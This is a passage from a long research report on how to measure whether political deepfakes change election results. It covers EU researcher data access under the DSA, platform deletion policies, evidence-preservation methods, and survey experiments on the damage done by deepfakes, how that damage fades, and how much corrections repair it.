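Researchers examined whether the platforms changed their moderation around the European Parliament elections that June, and found no significant change in what the platforms reported. The platforms may have done nothing special for the elections, or their entries may have been too vague to show what they did.

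The entries may be unreliable. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025) reports that platforms often cite a breach of their terms without specifying which term. X reported no automated moderation in the database, although its own transparency reports described some. The paper proposes that regulators or researchers independently check the entries by obtaining the moderated posts from a platform, working out what entries it should have filed and comparing them with those it did file. They would have to use Article 40 of the DSA to get the posts.

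### Who has a right to the data

Article 40 applies to platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large, meaning that about 10% of the EU's population uses them each month. Peers (2026) reports in *Digital Services Act* that Reddit joined the list only in August 2026.

Article 40(12) of the Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to data that is publicly accessible on a platform. Platforms handle these requests themselves, mostly through their research APIs. The right extends to real-time data "where technically possible", which is hard to reconcile with a 48-hour delay. Because the Act does not define "publicly accessible", platforms have been able to exclude small accounts, Stories, and posts that are no longer online.

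Article 40(4) covers data that the public can't see. In principle that could include a removed fake and the record of who watched it, if the platform still has them. Researchers apply to a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator, and the coordinator in the country where the platform is established decides. For most large platforms, that is Ireland's coordinator. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, show that their project concerns a systemic risk in the EU and file a separate request for each platform.

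The delegated act that sets out the detailed rules for this procedure came into force on 29 October 2025, according to SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*. Almost eleven months later, coordinators had not approved a single request, according to a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, which Bruns (2026) wrote up on 16 September 2026 in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act in Search*. Vetted access had therefore produced no results about any election by that date.

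That wait may be too long. ConductAtlas describes a 90-day deletion process at Meta that begins when a user requests it. If that process also covers individual posts, a fake that its poster deleted could be gone from Meta's servers months before a coordinator reached a decision.

The Commission has so far fined only X for giving researchers too little access to public data. The €120 million fine, issued in December 2025, also covered other breaches of the DSA. X is contesting it in court, and the US government has announced that it will join the case on X's side, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

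Meta and TikTok are at an earlier stage. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that both had breached Article 40(12), because their burdensome procedures and tools left researchers with incomplete or unreliable data. A preliminary finding is a formal accusation that the company can answer. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached* reports that Meta denied any breach.

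Both companies have since settled other parts of their cases. TikTok gave binding commitments on advertising transparency, according to Matheson's *EU Commission finds platforms' addictive design breaches DSA*. Meta made commitments on how users report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions. These became binding on 30 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Neither settlement covers researchers' access, and the Commission does not appear to have made a final decision on it for either company.

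In the United States, researchers have no general right of this kind and rely on what platforms choose to supply. *The Problem with TikTok's New Researcher API Is Not TikTok*, by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, describes this arrangement as voluntary. Researchers in the US can apply under Article 40, but only to study risks in the EU, not American elections. Duong and Naidu (2026) explain in *TikTok rewrites all US terms following the transfer of its USA operations* that TikTok's American service has had a separate operator, with its own terms for users, since January 2026. Academics in the US can still apply for TikTok's research tools, but the US has no equivalent of Article 40 preventing the company from withdrawing them.

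### The case for deletion

The deletion rules do protect people. Someone who regrets posting a political opinion may reasonably want it deleted everywhere, including from a university's servers. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to have personal data erased in many circumstances and treats political opinions as especially sensitive. Meta says its monthly wipe is meant to protect users by carrying changes they make to the visibility of their posts over into the research environment. Ruiz and colleagues found that most of the posts missing from the PoliTok-DE collection had been withdrawn by the people who posted them, and presumably few of those people were hiding a fake. A person depicted in a deepfake may also want every copy destroyed, particularly if it is sexual.

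TikTok has argued that loosening its safeguards to help researchers could conflict with the GDPR, and has asked regulators to clarify how to satisfy both laws. Bekavac and Mayer accept that platforms have real privacy obligations but point out that commercial firms routinely scrape richer data than academics may use. Requiring researchers to delete a post does little to protect its author's privacy if a marketing company still has a copy.

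Much of the conflict comes from applying one rule to every post. A platform could instead keep only those disappearing posts that many people saw. In the TikTok audit, a threshold of 100,000 plays would have kept between 32.5% and 42% of the posts that disappeared, and a threshold of one million plays would have kept fewer than 10%. Most people who deleted something would be unaffected, while a fake that could shift a national result would stay on record. A local election would need a lower threshold.

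The platform or an independent body could hold removed posts in a *sealed archive*, which approved researchers could query without taking data out. The archive's host would destroy the posts after a fixed period. To estimate exposure, researchers need the video, the times it was posted and removed, and the number of eligible voters in each political group who saw it, but not anyone's name. Meta's exemption for research on EU risks suggests that keeping data for longer is feasible.

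### Ways to preserve the evidence

Until such archives exist, researchers have to combine methods that each capture part of what happened.

| Method | Copy of the fake | Number of voters who saw it | Private messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time capture | Yes, if someone was monitoring the right account or topic | No, only views at the time of capture | No |
| Test accounts | Yes, if the platform recommended it to one of them | No | No |
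| Data donation | Sometimes, but often only a dead link | An estimate, if the donors are representative | Some |
| Sealed archive | Yes | Yes, if it includes viewing logs | Not if encrypted |
| Preservation order | Yes, if it arrives before the platform deletes the data | Yes, if it covers viewing logs | Rarely |

Real-time capture means saving posts as they appear, with software that regularly checks a list of accounts or search terms. A program that checks every 24 hours has a 50% chance of catching a post that lasts 12 hours, while one that checks every six hours will always catch it. However, the post must come from a listed account or match a listed search term, and nobody can list an account before it exists. TikTok's and Meta's terms also prohibit automated collection outside their official tools. Bekavac and Mayer want the EU to explicitly permit such collection for research and to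 give researchers access to posts that platforms have removed.

Test accounts can find fakes that nobody knew to look for. Stanford researchers studying rumours about the 2022 US midterms found many videos promoted on TikTok's For You page that keyword searches missed, according to Stanford FSI's *TikTok just announced the data it’s willing to share. What’s missing?* (2023). But a team needs many test accounts to catch a fake that few users see. If a fake reaches 1% of users, and each test account has the same 1% chance of seeing it, the team would need about 300 accounts, behaving like 300 different users, for a 95% chance that at least one catches it. Even then, the team would have a copy of the fake but no estimate of how many voters saw it.

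The most promising way to find out who saw a removed video is data donation, in which users download their own records from a platform and give them to researchers. TikTok lets users export a list of links to the videos they have watched. The links stop working once a video is removed, but each one still contains the video's identification number. If a test account or a monitoring program saved the fake, researchers can search the donated histories for its number.

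This would largely solve the problem that makes surveys unreliable, because viewing histories don't depend on memory. If 2% of 1,000 donors had watched the video, roughly the share in the higher Carney estimate, the margin of error would be about 0.9 points. Researchers could also ask donors how they had planned to vote, to estimate exposure for each political group. The main difficulty is finding 1,000 donors who resemble the electorate, since people willing to hand over their viewing history may be unusual in other ways. Researchers would also need to find as many re-uploads of the video as they could, because each has its own identification number.

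Donation is also the only one of these methods that gives researchers much insight into private messaging. Meta's Content Library includes WhatsApp Channels, which are public broadcasts, but not personal chats. The donated WhatsApp data from Uttar Pradesh fills part of this gap, although it covers only groups of more than five people. Donated chats also contain messages from people who never agreed to take part, so researchers have to remove names and limit what they collect.

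A preservation order requires a company to keep specific records before anyone has established a right to see them. In the US, government agencies can require a provider to preserve records for 90 days, with a possible extension, while they seek a court order for disclosure. Researchers have no such power, but a court that orders a platform to remove a fake, as one did in Buenos Aires in 2025, could also order it to keep the post and the viewing logs. The order has to arrive while the data still exists, so somebody must notice the fake within days. For encrypted messages, an order can preserve account records but not text the company can't read. Investigators would have to get that text from a recipient's phone.

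## What seeing a fake does to opinion, and how long it lasts

Viewing logs and donated histories can show who saw a fake, but not how it changed their opinions. The vote formula represents that change with *a*, the immediate effect on voting, and *d*, the share of that effect left when people vote. Nearly all the evidence on both comes from survey experiments, in which researchers randomly choose which participants see a fake, then compare their answers with those of participants who did not. Because the groups are chosen at random, the second group's answers can be used to estimate how the first group would have answered without seeing the fake.

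Experimenters have measured whether viewers believe the event happened, how much they like the politician, whether they would vote for that politician, and how much they trust the news. Only voting intention is close to *a*, and few of the experiments include it.

### Believing the fake and disliking the politician

In the largest of these experiments, a fake video was about as convincing as a fake headline. Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, hired a professional impersonator of the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren to act out invented scandals, and turned the footage into deepfakes. In autumn 2020 they showed more than 5,700 Americans an imitation news feed of real political stories. Some participants' feeds also included a Warren scandal, presented as a deepfake video, an audio clip, a text story or a comedy sketch that made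 the impersonation obvious. Others saw a campaign attack advertisement, and a control group saw neither.

According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, the video deceived 42% of those who saw it, the audio 44% and the text 42%. Nieman Lab reports that the preprint had put the figure for video at 47%, 17 percentage points higher than the 30% of viewers who thought the sketch was probably real. Some people apparently accept almost anything a survey shows them.

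The content of a fake made much more difference. In a second task, participants tried to pick out the deepfakes among eight news clips. 21% spotted a deepfake of Hillary Clinton making an uncontroversial point about her opponent's tax plan, while 89% spotted one of Donald Trump announcing his resignation.

In the preprint, the deepfake lowered Warren's rating by 4.53 points on a scale from 0 to 100, with a margin of error of about 3.2 points. This drop was not significantly larger than the one caused by the attack advertisement. Barari and colleagues conclude that video has no special effect on feelings either, but their figures are less clear on this than on belief. Ratings were 2.94 points lower after the video than after the text, with a margin of error of about 3.1. A true gap of six points would fit those figures about as well as no gap at all. Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic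 Threat*, did find substantial reputational damage from fake scandal videos but not from text-only fakes.

In a smaller Dutch experiment, a fake seemed to damage opinion only of the politician it showed. For *Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?*, Dobber, Metoui and colleagues (2020) altered five seconds of a television interview so that a leading Christian Democrat appeared to joke about the crucifixion. About half of the 278 participants saw the fake, and the rest saw the original clip. Those who saw the fake rated him 4.31 out of 7 on average, against 4.62 among those who saw the original, a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. Only 12 people remarked that the video looked manipulated, although the researchers admit that his mouth sometimes moved like a ventriloquist's dummy's.

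People who saw the fake rated his party 4.46 out of 10 and the control group rated it 4.76, a gap too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size. The party's rating is probably the better guide to votes, because Dutch ballots count towards a party's seats.

### Does seeing through a fake protect its target?

According to Washington University's account, Lucas argues that the more controversial the event in a deepfake, the less credible it is, which limits its potential to cause a scandal.

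*Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* (2024) reports an experiment with 1,187 people in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants found a deepfake of a prominent Democrat much more credible when the words were plausible, but the implausible versions did more damage to the politician. In *Beyond Credibility* (2025), an experiment with 802 people, a deepfake that participants rated low in credibility still harmed their view of the politician it depicted.

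These averages don't establish that people who disbelieve a fake think worse of its target. Suppose only believers change their ratings of the politician. If 60% of viewers believe a mild fake and each lowers their rating by two points, the average falls by 1.2 points. If only 20% believe an outrageous fake but each lowers their rating by ten points, the average falls by two points.

Comparing the disbelievers with the control group would be biased, because people who reject a damaging fake are more likely to be the politician's supporters, who would have given a higher rating anyway. A better test is to tell a random half of the participants beforehand that the video is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky did something close to this in experiments published in 2026.

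The vote formula works as long as the average damage is right, no matter which voters account for it. A survey showing that most voters disbelieved a fake is still weak evidence that the fake was harmless.

### From a lower rating to a lost vote

A lower rating changes a vote only if it drops the politician below the alternative. Someone who rates Warren at 90 and her opponent at 20 will still vote for her after a 4.5-point fall, and someone who rates her at 10 probably wouldn't have voted for her anyway. If everyone's rating of her fell by 4.5 points, only people who had preferred her by less than that would switch. If they made up 3% of the voters who saw the fake, *a* would be three percentage points. In a polarised race they might make up half a percent.

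Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2025), in *An average Joe, a laptop, and a dream*, asked about voting directly. They had a first-year undergraduate make the most convincing political deepfakes he could with tools anyone can find online. One fabricated story was about Simon Harris, who became Ireland's deputy prime minister in 2025, and the other about Mary Lou McDonald, an opposition leader.

*Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters, but may not beat plain text* (Hedrih, 2025) describes how each of the 443 participants saw a true story about Micheál Martin, the prime minister, then one of the fabricated stories, then a true story about the politician the fake had not targeted. The fake came as text, audio or video, and the student also made a higher-quality version with a paid service. After each story, participants reported whether they remembered the event and how willing they would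 be to vote for the politician.

About 6% of those who read the text version "remembered" the invented event, compared with 14% for the audio and video versions and 25% for the paid-service deepfake. When the researchers asked participants to identify the fabricated story, between 76% and 78% could, but 33% also thought the true story about Martin was fake.

According to Hedrih, willingness to vote for Harris was 23% lower after the paid-service deepfake and 31% lower after the audio. Murphy and colleagues put the largest drop at 20% in their abstract. Whichever figure is right, it is a percentage drop in a rating, not the share of his voters that Harris lost. A fall from 3 to 2.3, for example, is a 23% drop, and much of it could come from people who were not going to vote for him.

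The McDonald fake had no effect on voting intentions, and the study's design makes it hard to tell why. The study used a different story for each politician, so the one about Harris may have been more damaging. McDonald's supporters may also have been more loyal, or her opponents may already have given her the lowest possible rating, so the fake couldn't lower it.

It could also be chance. If the 443 participants were evenly divided between two stories and four versions, about 55 saw each version of the McDonald fake, and some 220 saw the true story about her instead. A comparison of that size misses an effect as large as the Dutch one about half the time. The two Harris figures, by contrast, are probably too high, because the largest of several noisy estimates usually are. To distinguish between the explanations, researchers would have to test the same story about both politicians with many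 more participants.

A week later, 300 people took part in a follow-up. They saw both fabricated stories, and between 86% and 92% correctly identified the one from the first study as fake, depending on whether they had seen it before. Murphy and colleagues found no lasting change in beliefs or memories. But the researchers had told participants the truth after the first study, so the follow-up tested whether that debriefing worked, not whether the effect of a fake wears off by itself. Voters who see a fake on election eve are not debriefed.

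### Doubt about genuine material

A fake can also make people less sure of what is real. Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed 2,005 people in the UK different cuts of a deepfake in which the actor Jordan Peele speaks as Barack Obama. Chadwick (2020), in *New article*, reports that the deceptive cuts did not mislead significantly more people than the cut that explained the trick. But they left more people uncertain whether the video was true, and those who were uncertain had less trust in news on social media.

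The evidence that uncertainty lowered trust is weaker than the evidence that the video caused uncertainty. Vaccari and Chadwick randomly assigned participants to versions of the video, but they could not randomly assign uncertainty. They controlled for how much participants had trusted news on social media beforehand, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation, but uncertain people may still have differed from the others in ways the survey did not measure. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) found a similar pattern when they tested false claims that genuine footage was a deepfake. People who thought they were looking at a deepfake had less trust in the media, but the false claims had no direct effect on that trust.

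There is stronger evidence that people come to doubt particular genuine videos. In two experiments reported in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) told participants about deepfakes before showing them political videos. The information did not help them spot the manipulated videos, and it made them more likely to think real ones were fake. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of the research, describes an experiment by Ahmed and colleagues in which seeing deepfakes of public figures changed how participants perceived real information about those figures.

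Michael Hameleers and Franziska Marquart ran a two-wave experiment, with 788 people in the second wave, in which some participants saw a genuine video labeled as misinformation or disinformation. The label made the video less credible, and the effect was still there three days later. Participants' policy preferences did not change.

General doubt doesn't fit neatly into *a*, because it has no single target. It may reduce the damage from the next fake, but it may also protect a politician who really was recorded saying something terrible. Which candidate benefits depends on what else comes out before the vote, so a survey about only the person in the fake will miss this effect.

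### How long the damage lasts

To measure how an effect fades, researchers need a *panel experiment*, which questions the same randomly assigned participants again after a delay. Hameleers, van der Meer and colleagues ran two in 2021, one in the United States and one in the Netherlands, with more than 3,000 adults in total (*Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors*, 2026). Participants answered one survey, a second two days later and a third three days after that.

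Some participants watched a genuine political speech and others a deepfake. In the American deepfake, Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, seemed to sympathise with the rioters who had broken into the US Capitol, and suggested that Americans needed to fight to win their country back. In the Dutch one, the moderate Christian Democrat Sybrand Buma gave an extreme anti-immigrant speech about protecting Dutch traditions. Both messages contradicted what the politicians were known for. Some participants read tips on spotting false news before the video, and others read a point-by-point fact-check straight after it.

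Petrova's (2026) summary of the results, *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, reports that participants in both countries found the deepfakes far less believable than the genuine speeches, but their opinions of Pelosi and Buma still fell. Their political views did not shift in the same way, and Americans who had watched the Pelosi video did not start to support the riot. The tips had almost no effect. The fact-check made people even less likely to believe the video but did not restore the politicians' ratings. Most of the damage had faded by the end of the week anyway.

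Supporters of the two politicians reacted most strongly. People who already disliked them could not think much worse of them. This difference matters for votes because a politician can only lose votes from people who might have supported them. An average over the whole sample, including committed opponents, would understate supporters' reaction.

The experiment by Dobber and colleagues doesn't really conflict with the previous one, although its results seem to show the opposite. People who had voted for the Christian Democrats in the past five years rated the politician almost the same whether or not they had seen the fake (4.89 and 4.95), while other people rated him 0.42 points lower after seeing it. Dobber and colleagues suggest that loyal voters explained the joke away. But only 60 participants had voted for the party, so the margin of error on the 0.06-point difference is almost half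 a point, and the gap between loyal voters and the rest could easily be chance.

Dobber and colleagues also report that the fake did hurt the politician and his party among very religious people who had voted for the party. That group had only 24 participants, 14 of whom saw the fake, so the result is only a hint of what a carefully targeted fake might do.

Seeing the video twice did more damage to Pelosi's standing among American participants than seeing it once, but did not make them believe it more. *Repeated exposure to deepfakes makes you more likely to believe their claims*, from NTU Singapore, reports on an international study in which people who had encountered the same deepfake repeatedly were more likely to accept its claims. Familiarity may increase belief less when the claim is as outlandish as Pelosi siding with the rioters. In either case, a fake that circulates for several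 days can do more harm than a survey that shows it once suggests.

### Half-lives

The *half-life* of an effect is the time it takes for half of it to disappear. If an effect fades at a steady rate, the share left is:

**d = 0.5^(t/h)**

Here *t* is the time since a voter saw the fake and *h* is the half-life, in the same units. The table uses the shortest and longest half-lives that Hill and colleagues estimated for campaign advertising, one day and four days.

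| Share of the effect left after | 1 day | 2 days | 5 days | 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life of one day | 50% | 25% | 3% | 1% |
| Half-life of four days | 84% | 71% | 42% | 30% |

Suppose 500,000 people who have yet to vote see a fake that immediately lowers their probability of voting for its target by two percentage points. If they all voted immediately, the target would lose 10,000 votes. If they vote a day later and nobody corrects the fake, the loss is 5,000 votes with the short half-life and 8,400 with the long one. If they vote a week later, it is about 80 votes or about 3,000. The estimated loss with the long half-life is therefore about 1.7 times as large as with the short one after a day, and nearly 40 times as large after a week.

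The three-wave experiments suggest that the damage has a half-life below four days. A four-day half-life would have left 42% of the damage at the last survey, after five days, which is hard to call largely faded. If a quarter remained at that point, the half-life was 2.5 days, and if a tenth remained, it was 1.5 days.

The Texas advertising experiment by Alan Gerber and colleagues also suggests that effects fade quickly. The advertisements' effect would have averaged about 2.7 points over the week after they ran if its half-life were four days, and about one point if it were one day. The team found essentially no remaining effect, so the half-life may be even shorter than a day, but the experiment covered too few media markets to be sure.

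Fading is hard to measure because the effect shrinks while the noise stays the same. In the Warren experiment, the effect was 4.53 points, large enough to detect with a margin of error of 3.2 points. After one half-life, it would have been 2.27 points. If the researchers had measured again then with the same margin of error, they would probably have found no statistically significant effect, and might have concluded that it was gone when half of it remained. They would have needed about four times as many participants for an 80% chance of detecting the remaining effect.

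A steady half-life also assumes that the whole effect eventually fades, which was not quite true of presidential advertising. If a tenth of a fake's effect were permanent and the rest had a half-life of one day, 11% would be left after a week, compared with 1% in the table. A five-day experiment is too short to distinguish a small permanent effect from one that is still fading.

### Could the damage grow instead?

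Psychologists have argued for decades about the *sleeper effect*, in which a message becomes more persuasive with time. During the Second World War, Carl Hovland and other researchers working for the US Army found that soldiers who watched a propaganda film were closer to its position on some questions after nine weeks than after five days. The usual explanation is that people discount a message because they distrust its source, then forget the reason for their distrust sooner than they forget the message.

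Deepfakes seem like good candidates. A viewer may suspect at first that a video is fake and later remember only that the candidate said something awful. Suppose a fake would lower a candidate's rating by six points if viewers fully believed it, but their suspicion cancels four of those points. The immediate damage is two points. If the memory of the message has a half-life of four days and the suspicion a half-life of one day, the damage after two days is:

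**6 × 0.71 − 4 × 0.25 = 3.2 points**

The effect then falls again, to about 1.8 points after a week. On these invented numbers, a fake would harm a candidate most about two days after people saw it, and a survey taken right after exposure would underestimate the damage.

The evidence for the sleeper effect is mixed. Paulette Gillig and Anthony Greenwald repeatedly failed to produce it in experiments they published in 1974, and asked whether it was time to give up on the idea. In 1988 Greenwald, Anthony Pratkanis and others did produce it reliably, but only under narrow conditions. Participants had to pay attention to the arguments, and the reason to distrust the message had to come after it.

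A viewer who notices strange lip movements has a reason to distrust the message while watching it, so the conditions for a sleeper effect don't hold. A convincing fake that is later denied fits them somewhat better. In the three-wave experiments, most viewers doubted what they saw, and one of the surveys came two days after the first, when the effect peaks in the invented example. Petrova describes damage that faded over the week and mentions no increase. This is evidence against a large sleeper effect for implausible fakes over a few days. An effect could still appear after nine weeks, the gap between Hovland's film and his second measurement, but that would be too late to change votes if the fake came out on the last weekend of a campaign.

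### From a survey to an election

In most of these experiments, participants watched the fake because the survey showed it to them. People scrolling through a feed can leave before the damaging line and still be counted as viewers. If only 40% of those viewers stay long enough, and they react like the average participant, the real effect per viewer is 40% of the experimental one. But the people who stay may differ from the average participant. A politician's opponents, for example, may enjoy a humiliating video and watch it to the end, but they weren't going to vote for the politician anyway.

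Barari and colleagues reduced this problem by showing participants the fake among other stories in an imitation news feed. Some of the problem remains, because paid participants may read a feed more closely than people normally do.

Nobody has a reliable rate for converting an effect measured in a survey experiment into a lasting effect outside one. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) considered a video that shifted opinion on an immigration policy by 16 percentage points in a survey experiment. It asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners to guess how much of that effect would remain a day later if the video ran as an unskippable YouTube advertisement. If 10% remained, the effect would be 1.6 points, and if 1% remained, it would be 0.16 points. Neither figure accounts for viewers who would skip the video if they could.

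Taking part in a survey can also make people more suspicious than usual. About 14% of the Irish participants guessed that the study was about misinformation. Suspicious participants may resist a fake that would have influenced them on their phone, which makes experiments understate the effect, while forced viewing makes them overstate it.

#### People who don't come back

Panel experiments can also make an effect seem to fade when it hasn't, because some participants drop out between surveys. Suppose 1,000 people see a fake, and 100 of them each lower their rating of the politician by 20 points while the rest don't react. The average effect is two points. If 50 of those 100 are too annoyed to return and everyone else does, the second survey will show an average effect of about 1.1 points. Almost half the effect will seem to have faded, although nobody changed their mind between surveys and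 95% of the participants came back.

Researchers usually check by comparing how many people return from each group. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), a study of political discussion, 82% returned after at least four weeks, with no evidence that the rate differed between groups. This comparison would reveal the dropout in the example if everyone in the control group returned. It would miss the problem if the fake drove away some supporters and a boring control video drove away the same number of other people, so researchers also need to compare who returned.

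#### Which politicians, and when

None of the politicians in the American and Dutch videos was seeking the participants' votes at the time. Warren had left the presidential race months before the experiment, Buma had left national politics in 2019, and only voters in Pelosi's San Francisco district could vote for her. Dobber and colleagues deliberately avoided an election period.

People also already knew these politicians. A voter with twenty years of impressions of Pelosi can weigh one strange video against them. A fake of a little-known local council candidate could have a larger effect, because it may be the only thing the voter has heard about that person. Researchers sometimes use fictional politicians so that nobody has a prior opinion, but their results apply better to little-known candidates than to party leaders.

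During a live campaign, the damage could fade faster because other news competes for attention, or more slowly because rivals and journalists may keep repeating the fake's claims. Hameleers and colleagues recommend running future tests during real campaigns. Persuasion can also look much weaker outside a survey. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports that two months of persuasion changed little in a field experiment with registered US voters.

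#### Better fakes

The deepfakes in the older experiments were poor by current standards. Those of Pelosi and Buma had small visual glitches and used voice actors. Amacher (2026) compared newer deepfakes with real videos at Utah Valley University. According to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*, almost 60% of those who saw a deepfake thought it was real, and participants rated the fakes at least as credible as the real videos. Only 50% recognised the real videos as authentic.

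Audiences have also changed since 2019, when almost 75% of the Dutch participants who saw the crucifixion joke had never heard of deepfakes. Voters today know that deepfakes exist, which may make them more suspicious of both fakes and genuine recordings.

More realistic fakes will probably convince more people, but the number of votes they change may not rise in proportion. In the Irish experiment, the paid-service video produced the most false memories of any version, but the audio clip caused a larger drop in willingness to vote for Harris.

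## What corrections repair, and what happens without one

A voter who sees a fake on the last weekend of a campaign may never hear that it was false. To test corrections, researchers usually divide participants at random into three groups, or *arms*. One arm sees nothing false, another sees only the fake, and the third sees the fake followed by a fact-check. The people who see only the fake are in much the same position as voters who saw a fake that disappeared before anyone rebutted it.

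The difference between those people and the ones who saw nothing false is the damage. The difference between them and the ones who also saw the fact-check is the repair. Together these give *k*, the share of the effect that a correction removes:

**k = repair ÷ damage**

Suppose people who saw nothing false rate a candidate at 50, those who saw only the fake at 44, and those who saw both the fake and the fact-check at 48. The fact-check repaired four of the six points, so *k* is 67%.

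A missing correction makes the same four-point difference, but only for a person it would have reached. In the earlier example, 500,000 people are exposed to a fake, and a day later its target has lost 5,000 votes as a result. If a denial would have reached 30% of those people in time and removed 60% of the effect on them, its absence accounts for 900 of the lost votes, and the target would have lost the other 4,100 anyway.

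Researchers rarely leave the uncorrected arm uncorrected for long, which seriously limits what they can learn from it. In *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation*, Coppock, Gross and colleagues (2023) ran eight panel experiments during the last two months of the 2020 US presidential campaign, testing 21 false claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had recently debunked. At the end of the first survey, they showed the fact-checks to the people who had seen only the false claims, because they thought it unethical to send anyone away misinformed. They could therefore measure the effect of an uncorrected claim for a few minutes but not for a weekend.

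### Why a correction can fall short

People often keep using false information in their judgments after they learn that it is false, which psychologists call the *continued influence effect*. *Does truth matter to voters?* describes an experiment by Ullrich Ecker and colleagues in which participants read a news report about a liquor store robbery. The report first said that police suspected Aboriginal Australians, then retracted that claim. When the researchers asked why the shop owner had trouble understanding the robbers, some participants answered that the robbers were speaking an Aboriginal language, which the report had never mentioned. Most participants remembered the correction when asked directly.

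According to *Would I lie to you?*, the effect is often larger when researchers measure beliefs indirectly like this than when they ask whether the claim is true. That matters for elections because voters choose a candidate without being asked whether the recording was real.

Psychologists have two main explanations. One is that people store both the claim and its correction but later fail to retrieve the correction. In *Processing political misinformation*, both Democrats and Republicans changed their minds after reading why a claim was false, but partly believed it again a week later.

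The other explanation is that people don't update their mental model of the event. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) explain in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* that a correction can leave a gap in this model, which people find uncomfortable and fill with whatever information they have, including the claim they know to be false. This fits the robbery well, because once the correction withdrew the claim that the robbers were Aboriginal, nothing in the story explained why the owner couldn't understand them.

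The explanations lead to different advice. If people fail to recall a correction, campaigns should repeat it. If a denial leaves a gap in people's understanding of what happened, it should also explain where the recording came from.

In three experiments, political scientist Emily Thorson found that a false claim still hurt a candidate's reputation after people stopped believing it, even when the correction came immediately (*Belief Echoes*, 2016). She calls such a lingering change in attitude a *belief echo*. Thorson and Stohler (2018), in *Maladies in the Misinformation Marketplace*, describe one of the experiments, which had the usual three arms. The correction completely removed participants' belief in the false claim, but they still rated the candidate lower than people who had never seen it.

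Thorson's dissertation, also called *Belief Echoes* (2014), separates two kinds of echo. An *affective* echo arises largely unconsciously, because the accusation affects feelings more strongly than its correction does. In a *cognitive* echo, the voter accepts that the bribery story was false but reasons that other bad stories about the candidate are now more likely to be true. Affective echoes appeared across party lines, while cognitive ones were more likely when the claim fitted what a person already thought. A candidate probably loses fewer votes to cognitive echoes, since many people who have them were never going to vote for the candidate.

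### How much of the damage corrections repair

Dan tested corrections with 2,085 participants, using fake videos that implicated an innocent politician in a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal. Both cheapfakes and deepfakes damaged attitudes, emotions and voting intentions. A journalistic fact-check greatly reduced the damage, and sometimes eliminated it. This evidence is unusually relevant because the study asked about voting.

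Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, got a less encouraging result. Two of their three experiments used a video, apparently filmed in secret in a bar, in which John Carter, an invented local government official, seemed to admit taking a bribe. Some participants first read a warning that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake". A control group watched a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the confession. Everyone then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely yes), with zero labelled "impossible to say".

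In the second experiment, the average rating was 2.14 without a warning, 0.62 with one and −0.29 in the control group. The warning therefore removed 1.52 points, or 63%, of the video's 2.43-point effect. With only 34 people in the warned group, the true figure could be anywhere from about 35% to 90%.

The experiments also bear on whether people who see through a fake still think worse of its target. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who got the warning said afterwards that the video was a deepfake. Their average rating of Carter's guilt was 0.87, the same as for the whole warned group. In their written explanations, 28 of the 52 relied on what Carter had said in the video. These 52 were not a random sample, but selection alone seems unlikely to explain why so many cited a confession they had just called fake. The warned group also thought Carter less suitable for public office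 than the control group did.

The third experiment replaced Carter with an invented vegan influencer, who confessed to eating meat in a video made entirely with generative AI. Without a warning, 87.5% of viewers believed the confession because of the video, compared with 56% of those who were warned.

Spearing and colleagues tested a deepfake that accused a local politician without showing him. In it, an invented witness said she had seen him flee a hit-and-run crash. In two experiments with 1,250 people each, a warning reduced the effect of the accusation but did not remove it. In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. The warning and the unflattering introduction together removed only about half of the effect.

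Coppock and colleagues found that false claims had small effects on attitudes and that fact-checks fully reversed them. *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* corrects several of their published figures and puts the sample at 17,629. It reports that the false claims lowered ratings of their targets by 0.74 points out of 100 and the fact-checks raised them by 0.80.

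| Experiment | Correction | Outcome | Share of damage repaired (k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearing and colleagues, second experiment | Warning and unflattering introduction | Belief in guilt | About 50% |
| Clark and Lewandowsky, second experiment | Warning before the video | Belief in guilt | 63% |
| Dan | Journalistic fact-check | Attitudes, emotions and voting intentions | Most or all |
| Coppock and colleagues | Fact-check after the claim | Rating of the target | 108% |
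| Coppock and colleagues | Fact-check after the claim | Belief in the claim | 244% |

A figure above 100% means that corrected participants ended up better off than people who had not seen the claim in the experiment. The claims raised false belief by 4.3 points out of 100 and the fact-checks lowered it by 10.5, which is possible because some people already believed the claims before they took part. The 108% for ratings is much less certain because the two effects used to calculate it are both small. The data would also fit a correction that repaired only half the damage.

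### Why the results differ

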